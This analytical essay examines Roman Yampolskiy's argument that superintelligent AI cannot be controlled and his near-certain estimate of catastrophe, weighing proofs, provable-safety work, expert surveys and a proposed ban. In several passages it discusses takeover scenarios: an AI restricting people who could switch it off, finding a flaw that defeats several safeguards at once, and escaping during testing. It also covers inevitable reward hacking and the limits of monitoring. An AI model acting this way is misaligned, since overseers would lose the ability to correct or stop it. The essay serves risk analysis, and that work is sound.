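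In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Nayebi (2025) proves a similar undecidability result for agents that hackers may have altered in any way. He sees three ways to respond: restrict the kinds of agent people build, accept probabilistic guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the first, so he pursues the other two.

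His design gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority. The first is to wait for human approval, the second is to keep the off switch usable, and the last is to do the task. If the agent learns these goals accurately enough, he can put an upper limit on its chance of breaking the safety rules over a fixed number of steps. He also argues that checking any agent's safety over a limited period is feasible, and calls this a "decidable island". Such a period would cover thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An agent could pass the check and misbehave later, so auditors would have to keep repeating it.

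In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) instead studies how much N agents, including humans, must communicate to reach approximate agreement on M objectives. In the worst case, the minimum amount of communication grows in proportion to M times the square of N, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. He also finds that an AI learning from a limited sample of a very large space of situations will under-sample some rare disasters, so reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people wanted) is inevitable somewhere. This supports Yampolskiy's doubts about alignment better than the halting problem does, because it applies even to agents whose designers did everything right. But Nayebi recommends choosing fewer objectives and concentrating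 on the situations where failure would be most dangerous, and he gives algorithms that reach agreement.

### Theory and practice

Yampolskiy puts surprisingly little weight on the halting problem. When the cosmologist Brian Keating asked him about it in 2026, in the *Roman Yampolskiy* episode of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, he replied that designers don't pick programs at random and can concentrate on ones that halt, "So that's not the concern." Melo and colleagues make essentially the same point. Yampolskiy also said that none of the impossibility results in his paper is crucial to his argument, and that disproving one wouldn't change it. But then the proof must come from somewhere else, and a long list of results that each fall short is not a proof either.

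Keating also raised the physicist David Deutsch's view that humans are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Yampolskiy agreed that, in theory, an average person with a pencil, paper and infinite time could probably figure out everything, but said that in practice no human could verify a billion-page proof. He said that humans and AI may belong to the same class of computing machine, but that this "means nothing" for safety.

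That is a good answer to Deutsch, but it also weakens the argument from halting. Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory somebody could determine whether any program on it will halt. In practice, as Melo and colleagues point out, even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 states. If being possible in theory doesn't settle whether people can control a superintelligence, neither does being impossible in theory. The answer depends on what people can do with the time and computers they have.

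Yampolskiy next argues that more effort raises confidence in a proof, but never to 100 per cent. A proof convinces people only because some verifier has accepted it, whether a community of mathematicians, three peer reviewers or a program. Somebody must then verify the verifier, and so on. He notes that mathematicians have found errors in proofs that others had relied on for years, and that AI has found 30-year-old security flaws in basic software.

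Certainty is indeed out of reach, but this regress is much less troubling than the one about successors, because a verifier doesn't have to be as smart as whoever wrote the proof. It only has to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. A simple program could therefore check a superintelligence's proof, perhaps even one a billion pages long. The program's core can be small enough for a person to read, and a second team can write an independent checker for the same proof. Both checkers could still contain a bug, or a chip could fail, but more checking can make these risks very small.

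### Predicting the moves and limiting the result

According to Yampolskiy, nobody can predict a smarter agent's actions, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent. He told Keating that he can predict that a chess engine will beat him, but not which moves it will make. In the survey, he and Brcic concede that people could still occasionally make predictions that are imperfect but precise enough.

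The chess example shows that someone can know the result without knowing the steps, but here the result is the engine's own goal. To control an AI, people need limits that hold whatever its goal is, and chess has those too. A bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one, however strong the engine, as long as the software running the board rejects illegal moves. Randomness doesn't remove such limits either, since an ordinary die never shows a seven even though nobody can predict its roll.

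Computational irreducibility makes prediction harder still, because it affects even someone who knows all the rules. In Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, a computer calculates each row of black and white cells from the row before. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell's next colour is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, this soon produces a pattern that looks random, and Wolfram proposes that there is no general shortcut to a distant row. But some features of a distant row can be predicted without running the program. Black can spread only one cell to each side per row, so after 100 steps every cell more than 100 places from the centre is still white.

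So a process can be unpredictable in detail and still have limits that people can prove, if a rule excludes the bad outcomes. Rule 30 and chess have strict rules, but Yampolskiy compares a superintelligence to a chess player that can use "all legal moves within the universe". Its builders would have to create the restrictions themselves, and a cleverer system might find a move they had overlooked. Unpredictability also makes testing less reliable, as he says, because testers don't know which cases to look for. These are strong practical reasons for worry, but they don't prove that no adequate restrictions exist.

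Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further. They argue from the work of Turing and Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently general AI will behave irreducibly, making perfect alignment impossible. They would instead let AIs with different goals keep one another in check. In ten debates among language models, totalling 1,029 comments, openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones when some participants argued provocatively. The experiment shows that the open models' opinions were more varied and easier to influence, but it did not test whether a group of rival superintelligences would keep people safe.

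### Cheaper proofs, same specification

Some researchers want to build AI with guarantees from the start. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes three approaches: turning what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, building models of the world precise enough to predict an AI's effects, and assembling systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware.

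The second is especially hard. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says guarantees are "only as good as the model" behind them. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot will never hit a pedestrian, using a model in which pedestrians move at walking speed. The proof wouldn't cover a child who ran in front of the robot. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors engineers can measure, and correct them as they go. That could help protect the child if the agent noticed the error in time.

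AI is making the proofs easier to produce. Verified software used to require rare skills and a lot of labour, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that AI coding agents could make it practical on a large scale. Engineers might then prove that an agent can operate only on approved systems, or that a program can't read certain files. Such guarantees would rule out whole classes of security flaws, including some that a superintelligence might otherwise use to escape.

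A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, but not that the specification is what people wanted. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list is never out of order. AI could write both the program and the proof in seconds, and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

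This already happens in less obvious ways. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, automatic translations of plain-language rules into formal specifications are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. Monitoring an agent as it runs is the only method with demonstrated commercial use, and it provides guarantees for one or a few steps at a time. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably get the agents to complete the task safely.

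It is fairly easy to specify which files an agent may read, but much harder to specify that it must never talk anyone into something disastrous, because that requires defining manipulation precisely enough for a machine to check. If that definition is wrong, even a flawless proof would only guarantee that the AI followed the wrong rule.

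## Why does he put the chance of catastrophe near 100%?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Yampolskiy's P(doom) as 99.99 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

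Neither the show notes nor the free part of Jaimungal's note gives a figure. The number comes from other interviews, and in three of them it was the host who stated it: Lex Fridman in 2024, while introducing Yampolskiy on the Lex Fridman Podcast; Joe Rogan in 2025, according to the automatic transcript in Speak's *#2345*; and Nate Hagens in September 2026, on The Great Simplification.

| Host | Figure | What it covers | Yampolskiy's response |
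|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman | 99.99% "and many more nines" | AGI killing all humans; he then asked about the next 100 years | Compared control to a perpetual safety machine |
| Rogan | "like, 99.9" | Humanity dying, with no time limit | Called it "another way of saying" that indefinite control is impossible |
| Hagens | Above 99% | AI eventually causing human extinction | Said it "just represents the impossibility" of a controlled superintelligence |

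Yampolskiy told Hagens that the nines in his estimate of doom don't correspond to properties of any model, and that he would likewise put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. A forecaster would care about the difference between 99 and 99.99 per cent, because it reduces the chance of survival from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

Yampolskiy's estimate is based on his argument that control is impossible rather than a separate forecast, so it adds no evidence for that argument. It applies only if somebody builds a general superintelligence, so he can still hope that humanity survives. Musk's and Amodei's figures may include the chance that nobody builds one, so listing them beside his can mislead.

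### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy uses the term "perpetual safety machine" for software that never fails. He told Fridman that Fridman's question was really about the chance of writing the most complex software ever, on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years. People can't recover from extinction the way they can from the theft of a credit card number, which the bank replaces.

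If the chance of fatal failure is one per cent every year, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent after 100 years and under one per cent after 500. This supports Yampolskiy over the long run, but Fridman asked about a single century. For the chance of catastrophe to reach 99.99 per cent in that time, the yearly risk would have to be almost 9 per cent.

If a one per cent risk halves every year, though, the chance of survival stays near 98 per cent for ever. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half of its first-year level in the second year, a third in the third and so on, disaster is certain eventually, but the chance of survival takes roughly 10^30 years to fall to a half. Catastrophe is therefore nearly certain on any timescale that matters only if the risk is high and doesn't fall quickly.

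Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise. He told Fridman that defenders can keep up for a while, but that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large, and an attacker needs only one weakness. He described to Rogan a hypothetical system that makes a billion decisions a minute and one mistake per billion, and said that "in ten minutes, you are screwed." Such a system would average ten mistakes in that time, with about a 0.005 per cent chance of making none.

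This assumes that every mistake is fatal. If only one in a million were, a fatal mistake would still happen about once every two years, so his point would still hold. Even if every decision were potentially fatal, engineers could reduce the total risk over a century to about 5 per cent by adding three independent safeguards that each missed only one in a million. However, a superintelligence trying to get past the safeguards would look for a flaw that all three shared, so they would no longer be independent. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these situations people would face.

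### From lost control to catastrophe

Even if Yampolskiy is right about control, the overall chance of catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that somebody builds a superintelligence, that people then lose control of it, and that the loss of control ends in catastrophe. If the first is 80 per cent and the second is 95 per cent, the overall chance is about 75 per cent when the third is 99 per cent, but only 19 per cent when the third is 25 per cent.

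Yampolskiy's figure assumes the first step happens. Even so, a product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so 99.99 per cent requires at least that much confidence in the last step. His impossibility argument doesn't justify that confidence, because a superintelligence that looked after everyone would also count as uncontrolled, as would one that escaped control briefly and did little damage.

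His main reason for the last step is that an uncontrolled superintelligence will sooner or later decide "to do something with us". He told Rogan that it might see people as dangerous because they could build a rival AI or try to switch it off, and would therefore restrict what they can do. This is instrumental convergence again, and it is a better reason to expect people to lose power than to expect them to die, since a far more capable system might be able to disarm people without killing them.

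Yampolskiy refuses to predict how a superintelligence would kill everyone, since any method he named would be his own idea, not the superintelligence's. He says squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods humans have. That is a fair reason not to name a method, but he also told Hagens that nobody knows how to predict a greater mind, which makes it harder to be almost certain what such a mind would want. His chess example doesn't have this problem, because everyone already knows the engine is trying to win.

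Indifference is a better argument because it doesn't require the AI to want anyone dead. An AI that cared nothing for people might cover the planet with factories and power plants until nobody could live there. Ryan Greenblatt accepts in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that humans would die if AIs had all the power and no reason to keep them alive. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to spare people.

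Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85 per cent likely, either because training leaves the AI caring a little or because others, such as aliens it later meets, would offer it something in return for keeping people alive. The preference might still not save people if the AI were impatient, or if the delay would put competing AIs at too great a disadvantage. He also thinks AIs might kill people to make seizing power easier, or because they want to. Altogether, if misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die.

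These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. A commenter who shares much of his reasoning gives AIs at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance of caring even slightly, because that would require alignment to have partly worked. Using that figure instead of 85 per cent would make extinction the most likely result. The disagreement is about what goals an AI has after training, which a proof that control is impossible doesn't settle.

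### Worse than extinction, and milder

Yampolskiy also warns of suffering risks, meaning outcomes in which people would rather be dead. He says a malevolent person could cause them, as could an AI. He told Fridman that someone might use AI to torture people for as long as possible, and that a cure for ageing would let the torture continue beyond a normal lifespan. When Hagens suggested that this would require sadism, Yampolskiy replied that scientific curiosity about pain might be enough. He said he mentions suffering risks because fear and paralysis among the people building superintelligence are "what we hope for".

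He calls the loss of meaning "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. If AI did every job better than people, an artist or scientist might have nothing to contribute. Yampolskiy is fairly relaxed about this. He pointed out to Hagens that retired people already live without jobs, and he expects virtual worlds to offer plenty to do. He also describes a future in which people are safe but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo.

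The total depends heavily on whether the zoo counts as doom. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. On the broadest definition, Yampolskiy's figure follows almost directly from his claim that a superintelligent AI can't be controlled. But Fridman and Hagens asked him about the destruction of civilisation and about extinction, so he still has to show that losing control would lead to those outcomes.

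### What other experts expect

Yampolskiy told Rogan that surveys of machine-learning experts give a 30 per cent chance of doom. The best-known survey found much lower estimates. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and one version of the question asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Grace and her survey co-authors report that, depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon".

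A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives separate risk estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in May and June. One question covered an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. That is closer to Yampolskiy's condition, though it falls short of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

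The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some forecasters expected such disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance with superintelligence, which explains part of the gap between his estimate and theirs.

He could reasonably give such surveys little weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know machine learning well but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. But people who know those ideas well also give much lower figures than he does. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI for years, says 10 to 20 per cent, and Bengio said 20 per cent in 2023. The self-selected audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave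 an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before the talks.

### Whether the number means anything

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the use of precise figures in such cases "pseudo-quantification".

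Yampolskiy could reply that a proof makes records unnecessary, as it does for perpetual motion. But the impossibility theorems don't rule out all controllable designs, and they don't address whether losing control would lead to catastrophe.

He also told Rogan that studying the worst case is standard in computer science and cryptography. It is, but it doesn't establish how likely the worst case is. Finding a way to break a cipher, for example, shows that the cipher is unsafe to rely on, but not how likely somebody is to break it.

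In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a clearer way to express such uncertainty. His example is a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that haven't been seen. Belief, in his terms, is one in six, because the evidence supports a star on only one face. Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. Someone judging only by the three visible faces would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance, which Lohn argues is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk.

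Yampolskiy's arguments make a much better case for high Plausibility than for high Belief. Nobody can rule out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, but that doesn't show that it would. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) approaches P(doom) by classifying the ways humanity might survive. If there were four independent ways, each with only a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them failed would be about 66 per cent. To reach 99.99 per cent, Yampolskiy would have to show that every one was almost certain to fail.

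### A permanent ban

Yampolskiy's remedy is to keep narrow AI and never build a general superintelligence. He told Hagens that developers should stop training systems on all available data to make them as capable as possible, and should instead train each model for one job, such as folding proteins, so that it can't also drive a car or play chess. A ban would need a workable line between narrow and general AI, which is harder to draw for some tools than for a protein-folding model. For example, an AI that only writes software also has one job, but it could help somebody build a general system.

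Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban because a pause helps only if people can use the time to make superintelligence safe, which he thinks is impossible. Someone who found the risk unacceptable but thought the problem could be solved would ask for a pause instead. The case for a ban or a pause doesn't depend on a risk near 100 per cent, since a 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity is already a strong reason to stop.

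Yampolskiy accepts much of the objection that whoever stops development will lose to a rival. He described the race to Rogan as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing although all would do better if everyone stopped. But he thinks the competitors are wrong about what winning would get them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter whether an American or a Chinese company builds it, and a government that wants to keep power has a selfish reason not to build one.

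How well this answer works depends on how likely the competitors think catastrophe is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, mutual restraint at 0 and catastrophe at −1,000. If its rival holds back, building a superintelligence is worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of catastrophe below about 9 per cent. If the rival will build one anyway, and a second builder doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, joining the race is better whenever that chance is below 100 per cent. A government that believed Yampolskiy would therefore want a ban, but only if it trusted the other side to keep to it.

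Yampolskiy's remarks are mixed on whether people will stop developing superintelligence. He told Hagens that "Not doing things is very easy", but he had told Rogan that he doesn't think companies can stop, because investors would replace any chief executive who tried. He sees some hope in talks between Chinese and Western scientists, and in a letter from about 1,200 workers at leading AI companies asking the government to make a slowdown possible. He also noted that the US government had banned some models, but he thinks a restriction on release would come too late, because a superintelligence might escape during testing. In September he expected the companies to reach superintelligence "probably next year", then said more cautiously that self-improvement could start around then and that he didn't know how long it would take.

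*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also concludes that stopping the race requires all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November 2026 covers only that company's next training run.

Yampolskiy's arithmetic also applies to a ban on superintelligence, which would have to last for ever. If each year brought a one per cent chance that somebody secretly built one, the ban would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. A ban still has an advantage over controlling a superintelligence, because inspectors would be dealing with humans and could catch a violation before anyone finished building. Yampolskiy makes a related point when he says that groups of people can control one person because all humans have roughly equal power. But if computing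 keeps getting cheaper, inspectors will have to find data centres much smaller than the few enormous ones they could once watch.
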